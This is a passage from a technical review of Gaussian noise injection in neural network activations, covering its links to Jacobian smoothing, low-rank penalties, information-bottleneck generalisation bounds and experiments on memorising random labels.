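E‖g(h + σε) − y‖² ≈ ‖g(h) − y‖² + σ²‖J‖² + σ² Σₖ (gₖ(h) − yₖ) ∇²gₖ(h)

where ‖J‖² is the sum of the squared slopes and ∇²gₖ is the sum of the second derivatives of the k-th output.

The last term can be negative without limit, which would make it useless as a penalty, but Bishop showed that it drops out at the minimum. A flexible network trained on plenty of data learns to output the average target for each input, apart from a correction of order σ². The errors gₖ − yₖ then average to almost nothing, even if individual errors are large, and the term shrinks to order σ⁴. What remains is σ²‖J‖², a penalty on how sensitive the decoder is to small changes in its input. One can therefore replace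 small noise with this penalty, added directly to the loss.

Cross-entropy leads to a similar penalty, but its weight depends on the prediction. For a classifier that gives "horse" the probability p, Bishop's formula amounts to (σ²/2)·p(1 − p)‖∇z‖², where z is the log-odds of "horse" and ∇z its slopes. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 where the classifier is undecided and about 0.01 where it is 99% sure. So the penalty is largest near the boundary between horses and ships, and training can remove most of it for a photograph by moving the photograph away from that boundary. This derivation doesn't use bits, but it gives the same push as the example of the two codes.

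Unlike input photographs, activations have no fixed scale. If the encoder doubles h and the decoder halves its slopes, the predictions stay the same but σ²‖J‖² falls to a quarter. Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) saw this kind of rescaling in practice in *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*. When they injected noise only before the second or third layer of a network, the weights and biases in the layers before the noise grew very large, and so did the activations, which made the noise negligible. The norm penalty limits this growth, so smoothing needs it for the same reason that a limit on capacity does.

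The smoothing also applies only to the decoder. J doesn't include the encoder's slopes, so the encoder can still map two nearly identical photographs to distant codes.

### Noise in every layer

Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, extended Bishop's analysis to networks with independent Gaussian noise on the input and on every layer except the last. Averaging out the noise gives one sensitivity penalty for each noisy layer, plus a remainder made of higher derivatives. For the squared loss, which they define with a factor of ½, the sum of the penalties is

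R = ½ Σₖ σₖ² E‖Jₖ‖²

Here Jₖ holds the slopes of the network's output with respect to layer k, and E is the average over examples. They compared R with the remainder on networks with six layers of 256 neurons, using 250 random initialisations and noise variances from 0.1 to 4. R was larger than the remainder in every case and stayed larger through the first 100 steps of training. This is good evidence about early training but weaker evidence about the end of it.

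Camuto and colleagues then explain the effect of R in terms of frequencies. The slope of A sin(ωx) is Aω cos(ωx), so its mean square is A²ω²/2 and grows with the square of the frequency. A wave of frequency 50 has a hundred times the penalty of a wave of frequency 5 with the same amplitude. Any reasonable function is a sum of such waves. They proved a version of this relation between frequency and penalty that accounts for how the data are distributed. Noise should therefore favour functions with little high-frequency content.

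One experiment tested this by training ReLU networks on a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. One group trained without noise, one with noise of variance 0.1 in every layer but the last, and one with the explicit penalty R instead of noise. Networks trained with noise learned functions with weaker high frequencies than networks trained without it. This confirms the direction of the bias but does not show that the bias helps, because all ten waves were part of the target and the networks were therefore failing to learn signal. On SVHN, a dataset of house number photographs, networks trained with R and networks trained with noise had similar test losses throughout training.

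Noise in the input and in layers 1 to 4 penalises later layers more. The slopes of layer 5 with respect to layer 4 enter the Jacobians for all five, so the penalty counts them five times, but it counts the slopes of the first layer only once. In the networks trained with noise, the effective weights became smaller towards the output, which did not happen in the networks trained without it. With noise at a single layer, the penalty counts every layer of the decoder once and leaves out the encoder, so a smooth function of h may not be a smooth function of the photograph.

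R describes the average effect of the noise, but a network in training receives one random draw at each step, which also disturbs the gradients. In a follow-up, *Asymmetric Heavy Tails and Implicit Bias in Gaussian Noise Injections*, Camuto, Wang and colleagues (2021) found that adding Gaussian noise to the activations produces gradient noise that is lopsided and takes extreme values much more often than a Gaussian. This gradient noise can keep the weights away from the minimum they would otherwise reach. Averaging the loss over 16 draws of noise per step gave a lower training loss than using a single draw. On held-out images from SVHN and CIFAR-10, convolutional networks trained with R and no noise consistently did better than those trained with real noise of variance 0.1. At this noise level, the benefit seems to come from the smoothing, and the randomness itself seems to do some harm.

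### The linear case, where the two accounts meet

With a linear decoder and the squared loss, no approximation is needed. Let W be the decoder's matrix of weights. Its error on a noisy code is

W(h + σε) − y = (Wh − y) + σWε

When we square this and average over the noise, the cross term vanishes because ε has mean zero. The noise adds exactly σ²‖W‖², where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights. This holds for any σ because a linear function has no curvature.

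Poole, Sohl-Dickstein and Ganguli (2014), in *Analyzing noise in autoencoders and deep networks*, derived this penalty for autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their own input. They wrote that Gaussian noise on the hidden layer helped little in learning features, "as it simply does weight decay". A classifier of handwritten digits that started from an autoencoder with noisy inputs made 145 test errors, and adding Gaussian noise to the hidden activations raised the number to 159. However, their objective had no norm penalty, and only the two penalties together produce something new.

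Consider one direction in which the target varies, with standard deviation s around a mean of zero. The encoder represents this variation by an activation of standard deviation u, and the decoder multiplies it by w, so the prediction has standard deviation a = wu. The total loss for this direction is

(a − s)² + σ²w² + λu²

Many pairs of w and u give the same a. The cheapest of them satisfies σw = √λ·u, and its two penalties add up to 2σ√λ·a. So two squared penalties on the factors amount to a penalty on their product that is proportional to a itself. This changes the solution qualitatively. A penalty on a² would shrink every direction by the same percentage and remove none. A penalty on a subtracts a fixed amount:

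a = s − σ√λ, or zero if s is below σ√λ

With σ = 1 and λ = 0.01, the threshold is 0.1. If the target varies in three directions with standard deviations of 2, 0.5 and 0.05, the predictions vary by 1.9, 0.4 and 0. The network keeps the first two directions, each reduced by 0.1, and drops the third because it is below the threshold.

For many directions at once, the penalty is 2σ√λ times the nuclear norm of the matrix of predictions, divided by the square root of the number of examples. The nuclear norm of a matrix is the sum of its singular values, which measure how far it extends in each of its principal directions. The formula follows from the fact that the nuclear norm of a matrix A is the smallest value of ½(‖U‖² + ‖V‖²) over all ways of writing A as a product UVᵀ. Scarvelis and Solomon (2024) prove this identity in *Nuclear Norm Regularization for Deep Learning* and credit it to Rennie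 and Srebro. Penalising the nuclear norm is a standard way to obtain low-rank matrices, which vary in only a few directions. The calculation assumes free codes. With a linear encoder the same formula holds, but s measures only the part of the target that a linear function of the input can predict.

The result fits both the smoothing account and the channel account. In the smoothing account, σ²‖W‖² is the sensitivity penalty, since the Jacobian of a linear decoder is W. In the channel account, the best u gives the activation a signal-to-noise ratio of s/(σ√λ) − 1. If the variation is Gaussian, the activation then carries ½ log₂(s/(σ√λ)) bits, which is about 2.2 bits for the first direction and 1.2 for the second. The number of bits falls to zero at the threshold where the direction disappears.

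Tirer and Bruna's theorem is a special case, with the noise acting as the penalty on the weights. Suppose there are K equally common classes and the target vector has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. As Tirer and colleagues restate the theorem, the form of the best solution depends on c = σ√(Kλ), in the present notation. If c is above 1, all codes and weights are zero. If c is below 1, the codes within each class are identical, the codes of different classes are at right angles, and the output for the correct class is 1 − c. With ten classes, σ = 1 and λ = 0.01, c is 0.32, so the output is 0.68 and each code has a length of about 4.6. With a hundred classes, the same settings give c = 1, and all codes and weights are zero. A value of λ that works on one task can therefore reduce the representation to zero on another.

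Scarvelis and Solomon extended the identity to nonlinear networks by replacing the two matrices with the Jacobians of the encoder and the decoder. Penalising both Jacobians makes the network respond, around any given input, to changes in only a few directions. They estimate the decoder's Jacobian by adding noise to h and measuring how much the output changes. But their theorem also requires a penalty on the encoder's Jacobian, and λ‖h‖² penalises only the size of the encoder's output. An encoder that jumps between +1 and −1 from one photograph to the next has the same norm penalty as one that always gives +1. So the low-rank result is at most a guide for a nonlinear encoder.

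### Telling capacity from smoothing

Outside the linear case the accounts can disagree. The most direct way to test them is to replace the noise with the explicit penalty σ²‖J‖² and keep λ the same. If smoothing is the whole effect, the representations and the test error should stay the same. If it also matters that the noise makes codes indistinguishable, both should change, because a network without noise has no such limit on its information. The experiments of Camuto and colleagues support smoothing as the explanation for test loss, at least for noise of variance 0.1. Camuto and colleagues also trained networks without any norm penalty, so that capacity was not bounded, and the noise still changed which functions the networks learned.

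Another test is to vary the shape of the noise. The second-order penalty depends only on the noise's variance, while confusion between codes depends on its whole distribution. Uniform noise with a standard deviation of 1 never exceeds 1.73 in magnitude, so it cannot push codes at +2 and −2 across zero, whereas Gaussian noise puts 2.3% of them on the wrong side. If confusion determines where the codes settle, a network trained with uniform noise and a light L2 penalty should place its two codes just beyond ±1.73 and keep them there. *On the Importance of Gaussianizing Representations* (2025) similarly predicts that Gaussian noise should regularise more strongly than other noise of the same power, because it is the worst case for a channel.

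The same paper proposes measuring how much later layers damp the noise, as a stand-in for the mutual information between layers. This measurement would not help decide between the accounts. The mean squared change that small noise causes in the output is σ²‖J‖², so a network that damps noise well is by definition smooth.

Bricken and colleagues found the clearest case of an effect that small-noise smoothing does not explain. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 10,000 ReLU neurons to remove Gaussian noise from CIFAR-10 images, or from 256-dimensional summaries of them. The more noise they added to the data, the fewer neurons were active for any one image, although the loss had no term that rewarded sparse activity. When they trained with the Jacobian penalty instead of the noise, activity did not become sparse.

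The ReLU may explain this, because a neuron whose input is below zero has zero output and zero slope, however far below zero the input is. The Jacobian penalty therefore gives no reason to push the input further down, but real noise does. If the noise on the input has standard deviation τ, a neuron that rests at −0.1τ lets through 43% of the noise power, and one that rests at −2τ lets through 0.6%. In the experiments, the neurons acquired negative biases, which kept them off by default, and their weights specialised in distinctive image features, which could raise their inputs well above the threshold. Sparsity also appeared with Laplace noise, which has heavier tails than Gaussian noise, but not with tanh or sigmoid activations, which have no "off" side that blocks noise.

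The networks stayed sparse when Bricken and colleagues gradually reduced the noise to zero and kept training. A classifier trained with noise of σ = 0.3 had 45% of its neurons active, compared with 66% without noise, and its validation accuracy was 94.3%, compared with 93.4%. In small language models with three blocks, adding noise of σ = 3 before each feed-forward layer cut the share of active neurons from 17%, 18% and 30% to 6%, 2% and 13%, with no significant effect on performance after the noise was removed. AlexNet, an older convolutional network, recovered perfect training accuracy once the noise was gone, but its validation accuracy stayed at about 62%, compared with 82% for a network that had never had noise. Bricken and colleagues suspect the convolutional layers but did not establish the cause.

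## Should a representation that carries less about the input generalise better?

The noise and the norm penalty are used in the hope that a network that passes on fewer bits about its training photographs will overfit them less. Details unrelated to the target, such as film grain, vary at random from one set of photographs to the next. A decoder that does not receive these details cannot base its predictions on them, so its predictions should be about as accurate on new photographs as on the training ones, which would narrow the generalisation gap.

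The more unrelated details a decoder receives, the more likely one of them is to match the training labels by chance. With 20 training photographs of horses and ships, a yes-or-no detail of the grain that is unrelated to the subject has a 1 in 2²⁰ chance, or about one in a million, of matching all 20 labels. A match is still very unlikely if the decoder receives ten such details, but if it receives a million independent ones, the chance that at least one matches is about 61%. A decoder that relies on that detail will be right on every training photograph but on only about half of the new ones. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) argues in the same way that a short model does not overfit because there are so few short models that a bad one is unlikely to fit all the data by luck.

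The argument treats the encoder as given, and this is its weak point. Training fits both the encoder and the decoder to the same photographs and labels, so the encoder can overfit too.

### When the encoder is fixed in advance

Suppose first that someone trained the encoder on other data and froze it, and that h can take only m different values. A decoder for ten classes is then a table that assigns one of ten labels to each value, and there are 10ᵐ such tables. For any one table, the probability that its error on n training photographs differs from its true error by ε or more is at most 2exp(−2nε²), a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality. Multiplying by the number of tables covers whichever table training picks. With 95% probability, the gap is therefore at most

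√[(m ln 10 + ln 40) / (2n)]

With 50,000 training photographs, the limit on the generalisation gap is 2.8 percentage points for a 5-bit code (32 values), 15 points for a 10-bit code and 87 points for a 15-bit code. Every two extra bits roughly double the limit, so for a fixed encoder, fewer bits guarantee a lower limit on the gap.

This calculation counts the possible values of h, whereas mutual information and entropy are averages. Tishby had suggested that a code with an entropy of H bits behaves as if it had 2ᴴ values. *Do Compressed Representations Generalize Better?* (Hafez-Kolahi, Kasaei and Soleymani-Baghshah, 2019) showed that this is too optimistic. In its example, one value of the code occurs 99% of the time, and a huge number of rare values share the remaining 1%. An entropy of 1 bit then allows about 2⁹² rare values. If the labels of these values follow no pattern, a decoder cannot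 learn to predict them from any realistic training set. The paper proved that guaranteeing accuracy ε requires a number of examples that grows like 2 to the power H/ε, up to a constant in the exponent, instead of 2ᴴ. The rare values do little damage in the example because they affect only 1% of photographs. But the norm penalty also limits only an average, so it too allows a huge number of rare values.

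Other theorems use mutual information directly. Shamir, Sabato and Tishby (2010) bounded the difference between the mutual information estimated from a training set and its true value. If we estimate from the training photographs that h carries 0.9 bits about the label, their result limits how far the true figure can fall below that. According to Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues, the constants in this bound are too large for tasks such as image classification.

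*The Role of Information Complexity and Randomization in Representation Learning* (Vera, Piantanida and Rey Vega, 2018) bounds the generalisation gap in cross-entropy loss for noisy encoders. One term in the bound is proportional to the square root of I(x; h), and another grows with the number of possible codes divided by √n, where n is the number of training examples. For 50,000 photographs, √n is about 224, so ignoring constants, the second term exceeds 1 for a layer of only eight on-off neurons, which has 256 possible codes.

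In *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues proved a bound for fixed encoders that they summarise as

gap ≲ √[(I(x; h | y) + 1) / n]

The symbol ≲ omits constants and logarithmic factors. I(x; h | y) is the information that h carries about the photograph beyond its label, and it equals I(x; h) − I(y; h). If h records only which of ten classes a photograph belongs to, it carries 3.3 bits about the photograph, but I(x; h | y) is zero. If h also records the colour of the sky, I(x; h | y) is positive. I(x; h | y) is a better quantity to minimise than I(x; h), which can reach zero only if h carries no information about the label.

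### An encoder that looks up the answers

No guarantee of generalisation can rest on I(x; h) alone, because an encoder can store a table of the training photographs and their labels. With ten classes, it outputs one of ten fixed codes for each of the 50,000 training photographs, according to the stored label, and zero for every other photograph. The training error is zero, but the error on new photographs is 90%. h carries at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits about a training photograph. Averaged over all possible photographs, it carries almost none, because nearly all of them get the code zero.

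An encoder that recognises the objects could use the same ten codes. It would produce the same code as the memorising encoder for every training photograph, so the two would have the same norm penalty, the same confusion from noise and the same training loss, whatever σ and λ are. A tight bottleneck near the output therefore does not prevent a network from memorising labels. If training favours the encoder that recognises objects, there must be another reason, such as gradient descent finding it more easily.

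Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues proved the general point. Once the encoder learns from the training set, a low-entropy representation guarantees nothing about generalisation unless something else restricts the encoder. Kawaguchi and colleagues accept this, and their main theorem adds a second term:

gap ≲ √[(I(x; h | y) + I(encoder; D)) / n]

I(encoder; D) measures how much the encoder's weights reveal about the training set D. It is small for an encoder trained mostly on other data and very large for the look-up table. The bound holds for every layer where we could cut the network, so the layer with the lowest bound gives the best guarantee.

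In *Minimum Description Length and Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning*, Sefidgaran, Zaidi and Krasnowski (2024) dispute that this bound behaves as the summary formula suggests. They see no reason why I(encoder; D) should stay bounded as the training set grows. They also found that a supposed constant in the theorem contains further entropies. Adding these to I(encoder; D) gives the full entropy of the encoder's weights, which includes differences between training runs that are unrelated to the data. They suspect that another factor can grow exponentially with the entropy of h within a class.

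The theorem also applies to the network as people use it. If they switch off the noise at inference, the relevant quantity is the information in h, not in the noisy h′. Kawaguchi and colleagues show that one can substitute a noisy or rounded version of h by adding twice the largest change in loss that the substitution can cause.

Older bounds use only the information in the whole network's weights and ignore the representation. *On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors* (2026) restates the standard one. For a loss between 0 and 1, the expected gap is at most √[I(w; D)/(2n)], with the information in nats. A network that fits random labels on CIFAR-10 stores at least 166,000 bits, or 115,000 nats, about them. The bound is then at least 107 percentage points, which is consistent with the true gap of about 90. If we could show that the weights held only 1,000 bits about the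 training set, the bound would be 8.3 points.

For deterministic training with continuous weights, however, I(w; D) can be huge or infinite. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data* (2026) avoids this by measuring the information in a coarser version of the weights that has nearly the same generalisation gap. Activation noise does not directly limit the information in either version of the weights.

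### Moving the noise to an earlier layer

The look-up encoder has to look up each photograph before the noise is added. If we add the noise after the first layer, the encoder is a single layer, which has little capacity to store a table of 50,000 photographs. The later layers can still store the table, but they have to identify each photograph from its noisy code.

Suppose the noisy code carries 10 bits about the input. Each code is then compatible with about 49 of the 50,000 training photographs, if the groups are of equal size. With random labels, the decoder can do no better than guess the most common label among the 49, which is right about 17% of the time. With true labels, it can do better if photographs that share a code also tend to share a label. A simple encoder tends to give similar codes to photographs that look alike, and if most of the 49 are horses, the decoder can answer "horse"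 and lose little accuracy. Early noise can therefore make random labels hard to fit while leaving real patterns usable. Noise near the output cannot do this, because a deep encoder before the noise could already have grouped the photographs by their random labels.

Adding noise in an early layer makes classification harder, because identifying a horse from low-level features takes many more bits than passing on a classification that an earlier layer has already made. The capacity has to be below 15.6 bits to make it impossible to identify every training photograph. If the noise is added directly to the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, its variance would have to be about 140 times the signal power. Weaker noise would be enough in practice, because neighbouring pixels are similar and a photograph uses its capacity inefficiently. But a limit this tight would probably also hide much of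 what distinguishes a horse from a deer.

In 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10, Kawaguchi and colleagues found that as they moved the cut towards the output, the representation h carried less information about the input, but the encoder's weights carried more information about the training set. An intermediate layer may be the best place for the noise, although their theorem does not identify which one in advance.

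### Comparing the codes of old and new photographs

Sefidgaran and colleagues avoid the problem of the look-up table by considering the codes of n training photographs and n new ones together. They measure how many nats it takes to describe all 2n codes, and call this the minimum description length, or MDL. Formally, it is the average KL divergence between the distribution of the codes and a reference distribution Q. Q may depend on the encoder and the labels, but swapping the codes of any two photographs with the same label must leave it unchanged. It must therefore give the codes of training horses the same distribution as those of new horses. The look-up encoder gives training horses one code and new horses another, so no permitted Q can describe both in few nats.

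For C classes, Sefidgaran, Zaidi and Krasnowski (2025), in *Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning via Data-Dependent Gaussian Mixture Priors*, state the bound as

expected gap ≤ √[(2·MDL + C + 2) / n]

The norm penalty corresponds to a particular choice of Q. If the reference for every photograph is pure noise, N(0, σ²I), then each code costs ‖h‖²/(2σ²) nats. Let B be the average of this cost over old and new photographs. The MDL is 2nB, and the bound becomes

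√[4B + (C + 2)/n]

Adding more photographs does not shrink the first term. A code that reliably conveys one of ten equally common classes needs a B of at least 2.3 nats, which makes the bound more than 300 percentage points. The bound is useless here because a gap cannot exceed 100 points. It drops below 100 only if B is less than a quarter of a nat, which is too little to convey the class reliably. *Generalization in VAE and Diffusion Models* (2025) has a similar term in its bound for generative models. That term is a divergence between each example's code and a fixed reference, averaged over the examples, so more data does not reduce it.

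A reference that depends on the label gives a tighter bound. Suppose that the codes of the ten classes are well separated, that every training photograph has the code of its class, and that 5% of new photographs have the code of a wrong class. Suppose also that the reference puts 97.5% of its weight on the correct code and divides the rest equally among the other nine. Each correctly placed photograph adds 0.025 nats to the MDL and each misplaced one adds 5.9, so the MDL is about 0.34n. For 50,000 photographs, the bound is 83 points, while the true gap is 5. The bound in the 2024 paper has an additional factor of 2 in front of the square root, which raises even this result above 100.

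The main theorem of the 2025 paper is tighter when the training error is zero. The gap is then at most about MDL/n. With MDL measured in bits, this is roughly 50 points in the example, which is still ten times too high. Calculating it also required knowing where the encoder would map the new photographs, which amounts to knowing the test error. The bound explains which kind of encoder generalises, but it can't be used to predict the gap from the training set.

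It has nevertheless led to a better regulariser. Sefidgaran and colleagues trained networks on four image datasets and compared VIB, which pulls every code towards a fixed reference at the origin, with a regulariser that pulls each code towards references learned for its class during training. In five combinations of network and dataset, VIB raised the best test accuracy by 0.3 to 1.4 percentage points over no regulariser, while the learned references raised it by 1.5 to 6.9 points. On CIFAR-10 with a small convolutional network, accuracy was 61.2% without a regulariser, 62.6% with VIB and 68.1% with learned references.

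Papers from 2026 claim tighter guarantees for new methods, but under conditions that limit what they establish. Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, penalise information in a layer whose activations stand for human-readable concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing. Their theorem guarantees that the penalty lowers error if it is weak enough for the reduction in complexity to outweigh the added training error. The theorem therefore assumes much of what one wants to find out. In their experiments, accuracy rose for every model on a dataset of birds, by up to 4.7 points, but fell for several models on a dataset of animals, by up to 1.3 points.

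Zou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IBNorm*, add a step to normalisation layers that pulls activations towards their mean, and report a proof that this improves both the information trade-off and the generalisation bound. The function they use for this step must be strictly monotone, which makes it reversible, so it removes no information in exact arithmetic without noise. It would remove information if there were additive noise of fixed size.

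### Do ordinary networks compress on their own?

If less information leads to better generalisation, successful networks might discard information even when they aren't explicitly trained to. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) reported that this happens. They trained small networks with tanh activations and estimated I(x; h) and I(h; y) for every layer throughout training. *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory and its Applications* (2021) recounts that they saw a fitting phase followed by a phase in which the representations lost information about the input, and that they credited this compression for the good generalisation of deep networks. The compression was surprising because, as *Information Bottleneck and its Applications in Deep Learning* (2019) points out, the loss contained no term that rewarded it. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed it to the randomness of stochastic gradient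 descent, which computes each step from a small random batch of examples.

Saxe and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiments with other activation functions. Tanh networks compressed, but ReLU networks generalised well without compressing. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) describes two further tests by Saxe and colleagues. In the first, they trained on the whole dataset at every step, which removes the randomness of the batches, and the tanh networks still compressed. In the second, they trained a tanh network on only 30% of the data, and it compressed despite overfitting badly.

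The way information was measured explains much of the disagreement. These networks had no noise, so their information was estimated by sorting activations into bins and treating all values in a bin as equal. A tanh neuron with a large input has an output close to 1. If the bins are 0.05 wide, every input above about 1.83 gives an output in the top bin. As the weights grow during training, more photographs share that bin and the estimate falls, although the exact activations still differ.

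Goldfeld and colleagues removed this ambiguity by measuring the information in their noisy networks. They observed compression in several of these networks when the representations of inputs from the same class moved into clusters, so that their noise clouds overlapped. They concluded that the earlier, binned estimates had measured this clustering rather than a loss of information, and that clustering is the phenomenon worth studying.

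Later measurements support neither side completely. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, adapted the estimate to the range of each layer's activations and found compression in networks without saturating activation functions. The amount of compression varied widely between random initialisations, and L2 regularisation increased it. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) computes the information exactly, rather than estimating it, by using networks with low-precision activations. In these networks the output layer compressed, as did the last hidden layer with tanh, but no hidden layer compressed with ReLU. Networks with many neurons per layer lost no information even at low precision.

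Amjad and Geiger argue that the information bottleneck objective is ill-posed for training a network without noise. For continuous inputs, I(x; h) is then usually infinite, so the objective cannot be used to compare networks. If h can take only finitely many values, I(x; h) is finite, but it stays constant under small changes to the weights and then jumps. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and gradient descent cannot minimise it. With noise, I(x; h) changes smoothly with the weights because the overlap between noisy codes does. Amjad and Geiger therefore attribute the successes of bottleneck training to the noise and to the better-behaved objectives that people minimise in place of mutual information. The norm penalty is one such objective.

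### Information or clustering?

Researchers still disagree about whether mutual information predicts generalisation. In the 540 CIFAR-10 networks of Kawaguchi and colleagues, the average of I(x; h) over layers had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the generalisation gap in loss. A measure that also included the information in the encoder's weights reached 0.86. Vera and colleagues also found that the information and the gap rose and fell together as they varied the amount of noise. However, Chelombiev and colleagues found a positive relation between compression and generalisation only in the last layer, and Sefidgaran and colleagues maintain that experiments have shown no consistent relation.

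The high correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because the CIFAR-10 networks differed in architecture, weight decay and batch size, any of which could affect both the information and the gap. Kawaguchi and colleagues also added noise to these networks only to estimate the information, so the estimates may reflect how tightly the codes cluster. They then trained 216 small networks on a toy problem and held one estimate of the information roughly constant. A second estimate, of the surplus information, had a correlation of only 0.38 with the gap, and 0.41 after they added the information in the encoder.

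Sefidgaran and colleagues agree with those who think that clustering matters and that mutual information is at best a stand-in for it. The two are hard to separate in a layer with fixed Gaussian noise, because moving the codes of a class together also reduces I(x; h′). In a noise-free layer, however, a reversible change can scatter the codes without changing the mutual information. The two also diverge in the look-up encoder, whose training codes form ten perfect clusters while the codes of all new photographs fall outside them. Tight clusters on the training set are therefore no better a guarantee of generalisation than low mutual information, and one has to check where the codes of new examples fall.

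## Do networks trained this way memorise less?

To measure memorising directly, researchers give every training photograph a random label, or replace the photographs with random pixels, so that a network can reach a high training accuracy only by storing individual examples. They then train the same network on real data. A regulariser that limits memorising should lower accuracy on the random data but leave it high on the real data; if it lowers both, it has only made training harder.

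### How well networks fit random data

The test comes from *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, which also applied it to ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. With random labels, a network reached a training accuracy of 95.2% without regularisation, 87.8% with weight decay, and 91.2% with weight decay and dropout, which switches off randomly chosen activations during training. The network still memorised most of the random labels with these standard regularisers. On CIFAR-10, however, a small version of AlexNet failed to fit random labels with weight decay.

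Networks also fitted images of pure Gaussian noise, and they started fitting them sooner than real photographs with random labels. The paper suggests this is because random images lie further apart than photographs of the same class, which makes it easier to give them arbitrary labels.

How the labels are randomised also matters. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) trained small networks on handwritten digits with every label replaced by an incorrect one. Accuracy on new digits fell to 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from random guessing, because "never the true digit" is a pattern that also holds for new images. Labels drawn uniformly at random from all ten classes contain no such pattern.

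### Noise in every hidden layer

Tsvetkov, Malhotra and colleagues (2020) ran the most direct test of activation noise in *Adding biological constraints to deep neural networks reduces their capacity to learn*. They are psychologists who wanted networks to behave more like people, who cannot learn to classify 50,000 random images. They trained two convolutional networks, small versions of Inception and AlexNet, for 100 epochs (passes through the training set) on either CIFAR-10 or 50,000 images of Gaussian pixels. The Gaussian images were in ten classes and had the same mean and standard deviation as CIFAR-10 in each colour channel.

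They added Gaussian noise to the output of every hidden layer and varied σ from 0 to 1.2 in steps of 0.05, with four random seeds for each setting. No run used a norm penalty (λ = 0).

Without noise, the networks fitted the random images perfectly. As σ rose, their training accuracy on random images fell, reaching chance at about σ = 0.6. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped only slightly at that noise level. The two architectures gave similar results.

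Tsvetkov and colleagues also narrowed the first layer, from 96 filters to 2 in Inception and from 200 to 8 in AlexNet. On its own, this did not affect how well the networks learned random images. With noise of σ = 0.2 or 0.4, it lowered accuracy on random images further than the noise did alone. The channel account predicts this, because the number of activations limits capacity only when there is noise. Replacing the ReLU with a sigmoid, which keeps activations between 0 and 1, also had no effect without noise.

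In a follow-up, *The role of capacity constraints in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Tsvetkov, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) again found that noise was the only one of these constraints that could by itself reduce performance on random data to chance. They also confirmed that people learn very little on such tasks, even with few images.

Without a norm penalty, the networks could have made the noise negligible by enlarging their activations, but at σ = 0.6 they evidently did not do so within 100 epochs. A penalty might make a smaller σ sufficient, but these experiments can't confirm that.

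It is also unclear whether the noise worked by limiting capacity. The last hidden layer of the original small AlexNet has 192 units. Its capacity falls below the 15.6 bits needed to identify one of 50,000 images only if the mean squared activation is less than 12% of the noise variance. At σ = 0.6, that means a typical activation of about 0.2 or less. Wider layers would need even smaller activations. Tsvetkov and colleagues do not report the size of the activations. If the activations were larger, the layers had enough capacity to identify every image, and the networks failed to memorise for another reason, such as the smoothing effect of noise or the difficulty of training through many noisy layers.

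Tsvetkov and colleagues considered another explanation, that noise inside the network interferes specifically with images that look like noise. To test it, they set σ to 0.8 and reduced the training set to between 2 and 10 classes, with 10 to 1,000 images in each. Accuracy on random images rose above chance and improved steadily as the number of images or classes fell. They took this as evidence for limited capacity. But even if the noise did interfere specifically with noise-like images, 20 of them would be easier to learn than 10,000, so the result fits both explanations.

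There is other evidence that random images are unusually easy to make a network forget. *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with 500 Gaussian images mixed in, each with a random label. Projecting the first layer's weights to keep only part of what they had learned reduced accuracy on the Gaussian images to about 30%, with a negligible loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10. The networks had stored these images partly in first-layer weights that mattered little for classifying real photographs. A ship mislabelled "horse" looks like any other ship, so it may be harder to make a network forget that image selectively.

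### Was the noise on when they measured accuracy?

Tsvetkov and colleagues used the noise layer from the software library Keras. This layer adds noise during training but not during evaluation. Keras reports a running training accuracy while the network trains, with the noise on. Researchers can also measure the finished network's accuracy on its training images, with the noise off. Tsvetkov and colleagues do not say which of these accuracies they plot.

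Accuracy could be much higher with the noise off than with it on. Suppose a network has memorised random labels of two kinds and represents them by a single activation of +0.1σ or −0.1σ. The sign of the activation is right for every image with the noise off, but for only 54% with it on, which is close to chance. If the reported accuracy is the running one, measured with the noise on, a result near chance shows that the noisy network could not use stored labels, but the weights might still contain them.

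The contrast with CIFAR-10 holds either way, because the noise affected learning from random images much more than from real ones. But someone who wants to prevent a deployed network from reproducing its training data needs the figure measured without noise, since deployed networks normally run without it.

### Why an earlier study favoured dropout

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) compared several regularisers on CIFAR-10. They trained one network on random labels and another on the true labels for each regulariser at each strength. They looked for methods that lowered training accuracy on the random labels without lowering validation accuracy on the real data. Dropout did this best, especially when combined with adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to cause errors. Tsvetkov and colleagues read the results as showing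 that Gaussian noise in the hidden layers was ineffective.

| | Tsvetkov and colleagues | Arpit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data to memorise | Gaussian images | CIFAR-10 photographs with random labels |
| σ in hidden layers | 0 to 1.2 | 0 to 0.3 |
| Effect on memorising | Chance level at about σ = 0.6 | Weaker than dropout |
| Cost on real data | Slight | Lower test accuracy, as Tsvetkov and colleagues read it |

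The range of noise tested may explain most of the disagreement. Arpit and colleagues stopped at half the noise level at which random images became unlearnable in the later study. Their network also normalised the inputs to most of its ReLUs to a variance of 1, which gives those ReLUs a mean squared activation of about 0.5 at the start of training. Noise of σ = 0.3 then leaves a signal-to-noise ratio of about 5.6 and a capacity of up to 1.4 bits per activation. They tested dropout at rates of up to 0.9, which removes nine activations in ten, so they were comparing mild noise with very strong dropout.

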